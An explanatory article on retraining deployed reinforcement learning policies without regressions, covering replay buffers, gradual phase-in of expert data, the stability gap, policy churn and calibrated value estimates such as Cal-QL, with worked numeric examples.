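# Retraining a deployed policy without losing its performance: phasing in expert experience gradually

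## What repairing a deployed policy involves

Policy repair is further training meant to correct a policy's known failures while keeping the rest of its behaviour. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent such as a robot, drone or video game character chooses an action in each situation. Developers commonly repair a policy by training it on examples of correct behaviour in the situations where it failed. These examples can fix the failures, but a sudden change in the training data can also damage behaviour that was sound. Developers can try to limit that damage by gradually raising the share of new examples and continuing to train on old experience alongside them.

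### A robot, a grid and some lava

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. A robot on a floor of ten by ten cells starts on the west edge and has to reach a goal on the east edge, twelve moves away. Lava covers a few cells in the north-east corner, a little beyond the goal. The robot gets across in 95 out of 100 runs. In the other five, its wheels slip, it ends up beside the lava, and it makes the wrong move there.

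A *state* is the information on which the agent bases its decision, here the cell the robot stands in. An *action* is one of the choices open to it: a move north, south, east or west. After each action comes a *reward*, a number by which the designer marks outcomes as good or bad. Say the robot gets −1 for every move, a further +50 at the goal and a further −50 in the lava. The *return* is the total reward from some moment to the end of the run. A clean crossing has a return of 50 − 12 = 38, and a run that ends in the lava on the fourteenth move has −50 − 14 = −64. Many systems give later rewards less weight, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

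G = r1 + γ r2 + γ² r3 + …

Santana (2025) calculates in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 instead of growing without limit. The robot's runs are short, so γ can stay at 1.

Many learners choose actions using a *value estimate*, a prediction of the total future reward that follows an action in a given state. If the robot is beside the lava with the goal three moves away, the true value of moving south is 50 − 3 = 47, and that of moving east, into the lava, is −50 − 1 = −51. The robot takes the action with the higher estimate. It has seldom been in this cell, so its estimates there are poor, and if they are 48 for east and 47 for south, it walks into the lava.

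The training data are records of moves, each with its state, action and reward. A *demonstration* is a sequence of these records that shows how to do the task properly. The expert that produces it can be a person steering a robot by remote control, a hand-written program, another policy or a search procedure. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) used a search program instead of a human player to repair agents in Super Mario Bros. and in a lava grid. The program mutated and recombined successful runs until it had a varied set.

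A *replay buffer* is a store of past experience. The learner repeatedly draws a small random sample from it, called the *training batch*, measures how far the network's outputs are from what the batch implies, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. In Tappler and colleagues' experiments, the buffer held 20,000 records, with new ones replacing the oldest, and each batch held 32. A second buffer stored demonstrations permanently. *Original experience* means records from the unrepaired policy or the data it first trained on, while *expert experience* means examples of correct behaviour.

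### Why repair the old policy at all

The alternative to repairing a policy is to train a new one from scratch, which for large systems takes weeks if not months of computation, according to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 at a human-like level, took ten months to train, and its developers carried the trained network over when they changed the code or the game environment. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments on Atari games, an already trained network needed only 20 million more frames of play, with a better optimiser, to match a network trained from scratch for 400 million. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Tappler and colleagues, 2024) also gives the resources needed for retraining as its motive. It compares the usual practice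 of adjusting some settings and restarting training to a programmer throwing away all the code whenever a test fails.

The old policy also has a track record. Its developer has watched the robot cross the floor many times and knows where it goes wrong. A new policy might avoid the corner and fail in some place where nobody has looked yet. This advantage survives only if the repair leaves the sound behaviour alone, which ordinary retraining does not guarantee. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out that retraining alters a policy globally and may bring in new failures. (Their own method does without it. They work with controllers that have an exact form as a logic circuit, and patch only the faulty regions.)

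A repair aims to correct the policy's failures and keep its performance elsewhere, though not every definition includes both aims. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) formally defines only the correction, which succeeds if a backup safety controller rarely has to step in afterwards. Tappler and colleagues want the agent to behave correctly around the failing states and retain its overall performance. Kresse and colleagues require a controller that passes formal safety verification and departs as little as possible from the original.

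The two aims can conflict, and an average score can hide the conflict. If a repair fixes all five of the robot's failed runs but causes five others to fail, the success rate is still 95%. Each of the five new failures is a *regression*, a case the original policy handled correctly and the repaired one gets wrong. Tappler and colleagues saw regressions on the fourth level of Super Mario Bros. Their first round of repair mostly fixed the situations in which the agent had been failing, but it caused failures elsewhere and left the agent less safe overall. A second round removed most of the problems.

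### Two kinds of distribution shift

A distribution here is a record of how often each situation and each action occurs. Distribution shift means that these frequencies differ between two sets of experience. It is often unclear which two sets are meant. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers apply the term to several different comparisons. Two of these comparisons matter for repair, and the robot can experience both kinds of shift at once.

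Suppose the developer builds a repair set only from the lava corner, where a person steers the robot away from the lava a few hundred times and records every move. The corner cells make up perhaps 2% of the records in the original experience, but all of the records in the repair set. Moves south are rare in the old data because the goal lies north-east of the start, but the right sequence from beside the lava is south, south, east, so two in three moves in the repair set are south. These differences are a shift *between old and new training data*. If the robot trains on the repair set alone, no batch includes examples from the middle of the floor, where east is the right move, and a general tendency to move south fits the new examples rather well.

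Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AeroRSI*, measured such a leaning in a policy that flies a drone from camera images and written instructions. Their repairs were actions that avoid a crash or another failure, and 30% were turns. Over whole flights, turns made up 19.6% of the actions of a policy trained only on the repairs, against 15.8% for a policy trained on the same repairs together with ordinary successful flight. The repairs-only policy also collided on more test routes (32.0% against 29.5%). The damage was modest, and the success rates were nearly equal (57.5% against 57.6%), so a developer who looked only at successes would have missed it.

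The other shift is between the training data and the situations the policy meets when it acts. The repaired robot still spends nearly all its time outside the corner, in cells for which the repair set has no examples. Even within the corner the match is imperfect, because the person at the controls drives cleanly away from the lava, whereas the robot slips into cells that no demonstration passed through. Santana describes how such errors compound, as a wrong move takes the learner into less familiar states, where another wrong move is more likely. If the robot errs on just 1% of its moves, about 11% of its twelve-move crossings contain at least one error, before any compounding.

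A successful repair itself causes some of this shift, because runs that used to end in the lava now continue into cells the robot had rarely reached from that side. Wu and colleagues saw the same with their drone. A flight ends at its first failure, so later failures on the route stay hidden until the first one is repaired.

A repair set from the corner can also begin too late. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast for braking to help. The action that needs changing came several steps earlier, so the repair set has to include examples from the approach to a failure as well as its last moment.

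Neither shift requires the environment to change. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, uses the term "distributional shift" for a different problem. Its agent trains on one grid and is then tested on another, where the bridge across a lava lake has moved by one cell. Language model agents do badly on this task without training, but in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) they learned it, and their validation scores rose almost in step with their training scores. The test involves no retraining, so a policy that copes with a moved bridge may still lose old behaviour when its training data change.

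### The new-data share

Between training only on the old data and training only on the repair set lies a whole range of mixtures. Let d_old be the distribution of the old data, d_new that of the new data, and *a* the *new-data share*, the fraction of each training batch that comes from the new source. The distribution from which the learner trains is then

d = (1 − a) d_old + a d_new

The share *a* of repair records in each training batch can range from 0, which means no repair, to 1, which leaves out the old data entirely. In the robot example, corner cells make up 2% of the old records and 100% of the repair records. With *a* = 1/8, a batch of 32 has 4 repair records and 28 old ones, and the corner accounts for about 14% of the batch. With *a* = 1/2, it accounts for 51%. A *ramp* is a schedule that raises *a* gradually instead of setting it at once; Tappler and colleagues use one that goes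 from 0 to 1/2 in small steps.

The formula gives the developer direct control over the shift between old and new training data, but only indirect control over the shift between training and use. The situations the robot meets in use depend on what the repaired policy does, and the batch can contain only records from the two sources, whatever the value of *a*.

Papers report this ratio in opposite directions. Tappler and colleagues state the share of expert examples, which in a repair is the new-data share. Agarwal and colleagues, who train a new agent with the help of an older one, state the percentage of each batch that comes from the older agent's data, so a reported 25% means *a* = 0.75. Wu and colleagues put a weight on keeping old behaviour, and *a* is one minus that weight. Expert data can also be either source, since they are the new data in a repair but the old data when an agent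 starts from demonstrations and then gathers its own experience. Every ratio from here on is the new-data share, regardless of how the original paper reported it.

### Repair in the workshop and learning in use

The harm from a temporary drop in performance during retraining depends on where the training takes place. If the developer trains a copy of the policy outside deployment, they can test it and release it only if it passes. The copy may forget how to cross the floor halfway through training, but this harms nobody as long as it relearns by the end.

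When a policy keeps learning while in use, any temporary drop in performance causes real failures. *FailPatch* (2026) lists two systems, SOP and Learning while Deploying, that train this way across whole fleets of physical robots. Such drops are common and are known as the stability gap: old performance falls just after new data arrive, then partly or fully recovers. Suppose the robot's success rate falls from 95% to 70% for a thousand crossings and then settles at 99%. The dip causes 250 extra falls into the lava. The better policy then prevents four falls per hundred crossings, so it needs 6,250 crossings to make up for them. In some uses, even a brief dip is unacceptable. In the island task of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a robot that is not waterproof has to keep away from the water during learning as well as afterwards.

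Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate effect of a change separately from later adaptation, which they assess with measures including recovery time and final performance. When a developer retrains a policy and tests it before release, final performance is nearly all that matters. A gradual phase-in that reduces the initial drop in performance but produces the same final policy therefore has almost no benefit for that developer, although it helps considerably when a fleet learns while deployed.

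Much recent work on robots retrains the policy in rounds, between deployments. In *F4R* (2026), the developers refine a policy, redeploy it, and test it on both its previous failures and new configurations. They use the remaining failures in the next round. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a separate skill takes over where the policy got stuck, then hands back control so that the policy can continue with the stages it already performs well. Training then continues from the previous version of the policy, using the corrections but not the mistakes that led to them. Because the policy does not change while it collects experience, a drop in performance during training does not affect the deployed robot, but a regression that the tests miss goes out with the next release.

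## Why training on new data disturbs old behaviour

A neural network computes its outputs for every state from the same weights, so an adjustment that corrects the outputs for the lava corner also changes those for the middle of the floor. Researchers call this side effect *interference*. A table with one row of value estimates for each state would avoid it, because the developer could correct the rows for the lava corner without changing how the robot crosses the rest of the floor. Shared weights are still useful, because they let the robot act sensibly in cells it has hardly ever visited.

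Interference does little lasting harm while the training data cover the whole floor, because later batches correct what an earlier one disturbed. Forgetting begins when the data no longer include the old situations. In *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent trained on a small grid with walls until it succeeded in 80% of tests. It then trained on an empty grid until its success rate on the walled one fell to 10% or less. As training switched back and forth between the grids, the agent forgot and relearned the walled one each time, although in some runs the forgetting gradually slowed.

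Such forgetting can happen even when the network is large enough to learn both tasks. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018), when one network trained on three tasks simultaneously, the tasks barely interfered with one another. When it trained on them in sequence, performance fell dramatically on the tasks it wasn't currently training on.

A replay buffer can delay the forgetting of old skills. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents that learn to park a car, first in perpendicular spaces and then in diagonal ones. An agent trained with PPO, which uses only fresh experience, lost the first skill as it learned the second. An agent trained with SAC, which trains on samples from a replay buffer, kept the first skill for as long as the buffer held enough of the old samples. If the buffer discards its oldest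 records, the agent will therefore still forget eventually, unless it keeps revisiting the old situations.

Some forgetting occurs even when the new data look just like the old, so making them similar can remove only part of it. In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) divided image collections into chunks with the same mix of pictures and trained a network on one chunk at a time. With 50 chunks, the network reached 100% accuracy on each chunk, but its accuracy on that chunk soon fell to the level it achieved on unseen pictures. In a ten-chunk version, accuracy was 73.7% with all the data at once, 63.4% with similar chunks and 53.0% when each chunk held different kinds of object, so about half of the total loss occurred without any distribution shift. Accuracy on unseen pictures kept rising from chunk to chunk, which suggests that the network was losing memorised examples more than general ability.

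### Policy churn

A single training update changes a policy in far more states than the batch contains. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured this in agents that play Atari games by choosing the action with the highest value estimate. One update on 32 records changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of all states. More than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates such a change would take, and their median answer was 1,000. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states late in training, when the score had stopped improving.

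A preferred action changes easily when the estimated values of two actions are close. In the middle of the robot's floor, a step away from the goal adds two moves, so its true value is only 2 lower than that of a step towards the goal, when both are about 40. An error of 5% in one estimate is enough to reverse the choice. Schaul and colleagues found less churn with an algorithm that widens the gap between the best action and the rest. They also found far less churn when they replaced the deep network with a linear function.

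Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive an approximate formula for churn. Suppose an update corrects the value estimate Q for action *a* in state *s*, which falls short of its target by an error δ. For another state *s′* and action *a′* outside the batch, the estimate changes by about

change in Q(s′, a′) ≈ step size × [∇Q(s′, a′) · ∇Q(s, a)] × δ

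The gradient ∇Q measures how sensitive an estimate is to each weight in the network. The product in brackets is large when the two estimates depend on the same weights in the same way. The other factor, δ, is large where the policy is badly wrong, and repair data come from those places. Beside the lava, the robot's estimate for moving east is 48 and the true value is −51, an error of 99. An old record from the middle of the floor might have an error of 1 or 2. One repair record can therefore disturb the estimates for other states as much as dozens of old records.

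Churn happens even when the data distribution stays the same. Schaul and colleagues froze the distribution partway through training and saw about as much churn as before. They connect this to an earlier experiment in which a copy of a good policy was trained further on a fixed distribution of that policy's experience, and the copy's performance sometimes collapsed. The copy never acted on its own estimates, so it never collected the experience that would have exposed its errors. Replaying old records is therefore not a complete safeguard when repairing a policy, even though the records describe sound behaviour.

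Whether churn is harmful depends on the stage of training. Churn makes a learning agent try varied actions. When Schaul and colleagues removed both churn and deliberate random moves, performance collapsed in most of the games. A developer repairing a finished policy needs that variety much less. Tang and Berseth found that churn in value estimates and churn in actions can reinforce each other over successive updates, and that agents learned better when a penalty limited churn.

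### The first updates after a change

Training summarises the errors on a batch in one number, the *loss*. The *gradient* of the loss is the direction in which the weights would have to move for the loss to rise fastest, and each update takes a small step the opposite way. When a batch mixes old and new data, with new-data share *a*, its gradient is on average

gradient = (1 − a) × old-data gradient + a × new-data gradient

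When the first training ends, the average gradient on the old data is close to zero, because otherwise further training would still reduce the loss on that data. The old records therefore contribute almost nothing on average to the first repair update, however many there are. In a batch of 28 old records and 4 repair records, the 4 repair records determine nearly the whole direction of the step. The gradient from the old records starts to counteract the change only after the weights have moved far enough to damage old behaviour.

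De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, proposed this explanation and measured near-zero gradients on replayed images just after a change of task. Methods that penalise departures from the old network have the same weakness, because the new network is identical to the old one before the first update, so the penalty and its gradient are zero.

An example with only two weights, *x* and *y*, shows what can happen next. Let the losses be

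L_old = ½ (100x² + 0.1y²)

L_new = ½ (10x² + 18x(y − 1) + 10(y − 1)²)

The old loss is lowest at (0, 0), where the first training ended. It rises steeply if *x* changes but hardly at all if *y* does. The new loss is lowest at (0, 1), where the old loss is only 0.05. So the repair could raise *y* from 0 to about 1 without changing *x*, and do almost no damage to the old behaviour.

Gradient descent takes a different route. At (0, 0) the old-data gradient is zero and the new-data gradient is (−9, −10), so the first step raises *x* nearly as much as *y*. With *a* = 1/2 from the start and very small steps, the weights pass through about (0.065, 0.21), where the old loss peaks at 0.212. By then the two gradients cancel in *x*. As *y* continues to rise, the new-data gradient stops pushing *x* up, and the weights settle at about (0.001, 0.99) with an old loss of 0.049, less than a quarter of its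 peak.

If *a* instead rises from 0 to 1/2 slowly enough for the weights to settle at every stage, *x* never exceeds about 0.001, and the old loss climbs to 0.049 without a peak. Most of the movement happens at very low shares, with *y* reaching 0.50 at a share of 1% and 0.92 at 10%, so a ramp in this example has to be slowest at the beginning.

Fixing *a* at 1/4 from the first update also avoids the peak, without a ramp. The old loss never exceeds its final value of 0.047, and the new loss ends at 0.004 instead of 0.0005, a small difference given that it started at 5. A lower learning rate does not reduce the peak, because with steps this small the step size changes how fast the weights move but not the path they take.

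The example proves that old performance can dip and recover even when the learner knows the old loss exactly, takes tiny steps and has no noise in its data. It cannot show how often this happens in deep networks, which have millions of weights and far more complicated losses. The numbers were also chosen to produce a peak. Without the term 18x(y − 1), *x* would never move and there would be no detour. Practical training uses larger steps, random batches and optimisers with momentum, all of which can add disturbances, so experiments are needed to find out how large the dip is in practice.

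### The stability gap

De Lange and colleagues coined the term "stability gap" after testing image classifiers during training as well as at the end of each task. In one experiment, a network learned 100 kinds of object in 20 successive tasks while replaying stored pictures from earlier ones. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. During training, however, its lowest accuracy on earlier tasks averaged 0.5%, so at some point it had lost nearly everything it had learned about each of them. Researchers had missed these drops because they usually tested only at the end of a task.

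The gap grew with the difference between tasks. When De Lange and colleagues rotated pictures of handwritten digits by 10 degrees from one task to the next, the lowest accuracy on earlier tasks averaged 94.3%. With rotations of 80 degrees it was 69.2%, although final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 percentage points. This is some reason to expect smaller changes to cause smaller dips, but each of these changes was still abrupt.

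In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained on all the data from every earlier task alongside the new data, and accuracy on the first task still dropped severely whenever a new task arrived. This rules out the explanation that too few pictures were stored. They sketch the same kind of detour as in the two-weight example and argue that researchers should pay attention to the route of training as well as its goal. They tried to improve the route by adjusting updates that conflict with the old data, but this brought no clear or consistent benefit.

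Much of the gap in image classifiers arises in the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a choice of class. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) bypassed this layer and assigned each picture to the class whose average features were closest. They computed the averages from all the training data to isolate the last layer's effect. On one benchmark, the largest drop in accuracy shrank from 54% to 14% of the starting accuracy. The features had survived fairly well, which would help explain why recovery is often quick. The result may not carry over to policies, because these classifiers gained new classes with every task, while a repaired robot still has the same four moves.

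The most relevant evidence for policies comes from *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026), which tested four algorithms on two balancing problems. DQN and a version of SAC for discrete actions balanced a pole on a cart, while DDPG and standard SAC balanced an inverted pendulum. Each agent learned three tasks in turn. The tasks had the same physics and rewards, but each scrambled the four numbers that describe the state in a different way. Each agent also received a label identifying the current task. All four algorithms could learn the three tasks when trained on them together.

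At each switch, the researchers kept the network, emptied the replay buffers and collected 1,000 transitions (single recorded steps) from every task so far before resuming updates. Each batch then drew equally from every task's buffer, so the new task's share jumped from 0 to 1/2 at the first switch and from 0 to 1/3 at the second. They ran every algorithm with 50 random seeds and, early in each task, tested performance on all tasks every 15 steps.

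All four algorithms got sharply worse at earlier tasks after at least one switch, then recovered partly or completely. The drops persisted in control experiments that kept the old buffers and the optimiser's internal state, and in others that reset the exploration settings. They also persisted when the researchers averaged the results in a way that limits the influence of extreme runs.

Pusch and colleagues then looked for a less damaging route between the weights at the end of one task and those at the end of the next. They blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and tested the blends on the first task. For both versions of SAC, the blended policies did about as well on average as the two unblended ones, even though performance had dipped during training. As in the two-weight example, training had not followed a harmless route that existed. For DQN and DDPG, the blends performed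 much worse than the unblended policies, so a straight route would not have helped, though a curved one might have.

Pusch and colleagues did not test raising the new task's share gradually. Their findings make it plausible, for SAC in particular, that doing so would lead training along the better route, but do not establish it. Scrambling the observations is also a more drastic change than adding a few hundred corrections in one corner of a floor, where the dip in performance could well be smaller.

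### Gradual against abrupt changes

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) give the most direct test of a ramp in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*. They train on a weighted sum of the old and new losses and shift the weight from old to new in small, equal steps. On average, this has the same effect as raising the share of new data. In most of their experiments that share rises from 0 to 1, so the old data eventually disappear.

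An experiment by Patil and colleagues resembles a repair more closely, because the new data's weight rises to a fixed level and old data remain in use. A network learned ten kinds of picture over five tasks, with two kinds in each. After each switch, accuracy on earlier tasks dropped much less when the transition was gradual than when it was abrupt. This is direct evidence that a ramp can reduce the stability gap. However, Patil and colleagues show the result only as curves. They also do not state how much replay the abrupt version used, so some of the improvement may come from the replay itself.

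They made a cleaner comparison of performance at the end of training. They took a network that classified photographs from the ImageNet collection and adapted it to DomainNet, which includes sketches, paintings and clip art. One version gave the old data a fixed weight of one half for part of the training and then dropped them. The other started with only old data and reduced their weight steadily to zero over the same period, so both schedules gave the old data the same total weight. When the network switched abruptly to training with no old data, it kept an ImageNet accuracy of only 14.0%. The table gives the accuracy it kept under the two schedules.

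| Part of training that used old data | Fixed weight of one half | Gradual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 68.2% | 68.3% |
| 25% | 79.0% | 78.8% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 75% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| 100% | 83.9% | 83.9% |

The results depended heavily on the amount of old data and hardly at all on the schedule. The gradual version learned the new pictures slightly better, with 76.4% accuracy against 76.2% when old data stayed in use throughout. These figures were measured after training, so they don't show whether accuracy dipped less during training in the gradual version, which would matter for robots that learn in use.

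Some of the benefit of a gradual transition may come from starting with small updates. Patil and colleagues tried switching tasks abruptly, without any old data, but starting with small updates and increasing their size. This worked about as well as a gradual transition for learning new tasks that scrambled the pixels of each picture, but it barely helped when the new tasks reassigned the labels. Out of 20,000 updates per task, the best transition length was 500 for scrambled pixels and 5,000 for new labels. A transition as long as the whole task made learning markedly worse.

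The same team also tested agents that trained first on a fixed dataset and then on their own experience. Across three groups of simulated control tasks, the average score was 77.6 with a gradual transition and 58.2 with an abrupt one. Much of the difference came from mazes in which the agent earns a reward only at the goal (83.3 against 46.4). On locomotion tasks the scores were 73.7 and 70.2, well within the margin of error. Patil and colleagues chose the length of each transition from results on these same tasks, which tends to overstate the method's benefit. They also measured how much the agents improved at a task rather than how much of their earlier ability they kept, which is the measure needed for repairing a policy.

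Gradual change does not always reduce forgetting. In *DRIFT* (2026), neural networks learned to classify items in a citation network while the mix of subjects changed over time. Smoother transitions raised accuracy during training, from 10.6% to 21.9% for a network with no protection against forgetting. But forgetting rose from 37.6% to 48.0% for a method that replays old examples, and from 38.4% to 53.9% for one that also adjusts conflicting updates. The paper's explanation is that blended batches give a weaker training signal about each subject, so the network retains it less firmly. Another possibility is that networks that learn more have more to forget. In either case, blending affected how the network first learned the old subjects, whereas a deployed policy being retrained has already finished its original training.

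Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, studied a different kind of damage, in which a network loses its ability to learn anything new. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and repeatedly replaced all the labels with random ones. After 50 abrupt changes, its accuracy on its own training data had fallen from 100% to the level of guessing. When each change was spread over 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, and two large steps gave a result in between. They also argue mathematically that a network near the bottom of a valley in the loss can follow that valley as it moves, provided each movement is small. The argument assumes simple bowl-shaped valleys, as in the two-weight example. The experiments do not test whether the network still knows its old labels, so they do not measure regressions. They are more relevant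 to a policy that goes through dozens of rounds of repair, which must still be able to learn in the last round.

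## How errors in value estimates spread after the data change

Interference can damage any policy that uses a neural network. Agents that choose actions by value estimates have a further weakness. They train each estimate partly on other estimates, so an error in one state can spread to states where the estimates used to be right.

One way to learn the value of an action is to wait until the run ends and record the full return. This involves no guesswork, but it measures only the policy that made the recording, mistakes included. Most learners instead combine the reward they have just received with their own estimate of what comes next:

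target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over every action a′ available in s′. The learner moves its estimate for the original state and action towards this target. This is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the learner combine parts of different runs into a better route than any it has recorded, but it also means the learner treats its own guesses about s′ as data.

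### Untried actions that look too good

Suppose γ is 0.95, a move earns no reward, and the best familiar action in the next state is worth 10. The target for the move should be 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. But the next state also has an action that never appears in the training data. Its true value is 6, but the network, generalising from other cases, estimates 14. The target uses the highest estimate, so it becomes 0.95 × 14 = 13.3.

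The policy now makes two mistakes. In the next state, it switches to the untried action and gets 6 instead of 10. One step earlier, it gives up a different route worth 11 for the move estimated at 13.3. The error also spreads to still earlier states. The estimate is 12.6 instead of 9.0 two steps before the untried action, and 8.4 instead of 6.0 ten steps before it.

Overestimates and underestimates of untried actions do not cancel out, because taking the maximum selects overestimated actions and passes over underestimated ones. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the consistent overestimation in training on fixed data to this process. An agent that gathers its own experience can correct an overestimate by trying the action and seeing the actual result, but an agent trained on a fixed dataset cannot, so the error can grow throughout training.

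Kong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Stable Offline-to-online Reinforcement Learning via Continual Policy Revitalization*, tested whether this explains why performance drops in offline-to-online reinforcement learning, where an agent moves from a fixed dataset to its own experience. They let a trained policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, collect 10,000 new steps. They kept the policy fixed while giving the value network between 0 and 5,000 extra updates on the new data, then froze the value network and updated the policy 1,000 times. The policy lost 34% of its return with no extra value-network updates, 42% with 1,000 and 50% with 5,000.

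More training on the new data therefore made the value network a worse guide. Kong and colleagues attribute this to bootstrapping. That is plausible, because in a separate experiment on a walking robot the drop in performance coincided with severely inflated value estimates. But the Hopper experiment does not rule out other ways the extra updates could have damaged the value network.

### Good actions that look too bad

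Developers who train on fixed data know about overestimation, and many guard against it by making the learner cautious. A common method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions

Minimizing the penalty lowers the estimates for actions the policy would choose and raises those for actions in the data, so untried actions look less attractive. But nothing stops the estimates from falling far below the true values, which causes a different failure once new data arrive.

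Suppose a good action is worth 10 but cautious training has left its estimate at 3. While all the estimates are similarly low, the ranking is right and the policy behaves well. Then the agent tries a mediocre new action and observes a return of 5. The estimate for the new action rises to 5 while the estimate for the good action stays at 3, so the policy switches to the worse action. It recovers only when further experience has raised the estimate for the good action.

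Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, call this early loss "unlearning". They trained a simulated robot arm with CQL to pick up an object and put it in a bowl. When the arm began to learn from its own experience, its success rate fell and its value estimates jumped. The success rate recovered as the estimates reached a realistic range.

Their remedy limits the caution. They call an estimate *calibrated* if the average estimated value of the policy's chosen actions is at least the true value V(s) of following some reference policy from the same state. The reference is usually the policy that produced the dataset, because its value can be calculated directly from recorded returns, without bootstrapping. For the robot on the west edge of the grid, V is 32.9, the average over 95 crossings that return 38 and five failures that return −64.

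Cal-QL changes one term of the penalty, replacing Q(s, a) in the first average with the larger of Q(s, a) and V(s). Once an estimate falls below V(s), the penalty stops pushing it down. If V(s), the reference policy's expected return, is 6 in the example state, the penalty no longer pushes the good action's estimate down to 3, and a new action that returns 5 cannot displace it. A new action that returns 7 still could, so the protection depends on how well the reference policy performs.

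Nakamoto and colleagues also split the cost of learning in a way that shows why caution alone is not enough. *Regret* is the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets, added up over training. For a single decision,

regret = (best return − highest estimate) + (highest estimate − return obtained)

Regret is (10 − 14) + (14 − 6) = 4 with the inflated estimate of 14, and (10 − 5) + (5 − 5) = 5 with the estimates that are too low. Cautious estimates shrink the second term but can enlarge the first, and calibration limits how large the first can get.

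The comparison covered 11 simulated tasks, including mazes, kitchen chores and a robot hand. The table gives average scores out of 100 before and after the agents learned from their own experience. It also gives regret, where 1 is the worst.

| Method | Score before | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, then learning without caution | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
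| Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating untried actions | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Some tasks had severe losses that the averages don't show. On a task where a robot hand had to turn a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. The variety of the old data also mattered. In one maze, Nakamoto and colleagues used a narrow dataset from a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal. CQL's performance dropped at the switch and never recovered, whereas Cal-QL's did not drop. With a varied dataset, the two methods did about equally well. This is a risk for policy repair, because a deployed policy that nearly always does the same sensible thing produces narrow data.

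A later comparison, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL As Online RL Subroutines* (2025), supports the ranking. Further training with IQL lowered performance in almost every case, while Cal-QL improved the policy more often. In Hopper, IQL's performance dropped sharply, then recovered and ended above its starting point after a million steps, so a developer who stopped earlier would have concluded that the training had failed.

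### A warm-up before the first update

Cal-QL keeps training on the old dataset alongside new experience. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested training without the old data. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rate of agents trained with CQL and IQL fell to nearly 0% and did not recover. Cal-QL's success rate dropped and recovered, but hardly improved on its starting level. All three methods worked when the old data stayed in use.

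The value networks fitted the new data well in every version, but their errors on the old data grew as the share of new data rose from 0.75 to 1. Estimates for the new experience also fell too low at first, which Zhou and colleagues explain as a "downward spiral". The first new records lead to states where the network has to estimate unfamiliar actions, and cautious training has made those estimates low. If the next action is worth 10 and its estimate is 3, the target is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 instead of 9.5. That low target lowers the estimate for the current step, which in turn lowers the target for the step before. Keeping the cautious penalty on pushes the estimates down further. The policy has already changed for the worse by the time the estimates recover.

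Warm-Start RL avoids this by delaying the first update. The trained policy acts unchanged for 5,000 steps and stores the experience in an initially empty replay buffer. The policy and value network then both learn from this buffer through ordinary, non-conservative reinforcement learning, while the agent keeps adding new experience. The old dataset is no longer needed.

In seven simulated tasks, Warm-Start RL learned faster and scored higher than other methods that discarded the old data, and it matched or beat methods that kept the data. On a real robot arm that had to fit a block with pegs into a frame, it raised the success rate from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, with 11 minutes of warm-up and seven of learning. A rival method that started with an untrained network and the same old data failed all 20 attempts after 50 minutes. This comparison is stronger evidence for starting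 from a trained policy than for the warm-up.

The warm-up softens the change of data in two ways. The unchanged policy mostly visits familiar states and takes familiar actions, so the first training batches resemble the old data far more than random exploration would. Later experience then enters the batches gradually. If the learner samples evenly from the buffer, then after *n* further steps the share of records gathered since the policy began to change is

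share = n / (5,000 + n)

The share is 0 at the first update, 17% after 1,000 steps, 50% after 5,000 and 90% after 45,000. This ramp happens without anyone setting a schedule, and it is steepest at the start, when the two-weight example needed the slowest increase. That may do little harm here, because the policy has hardly changed during the first thousand steps and its new records still look much like those from the warm-up.

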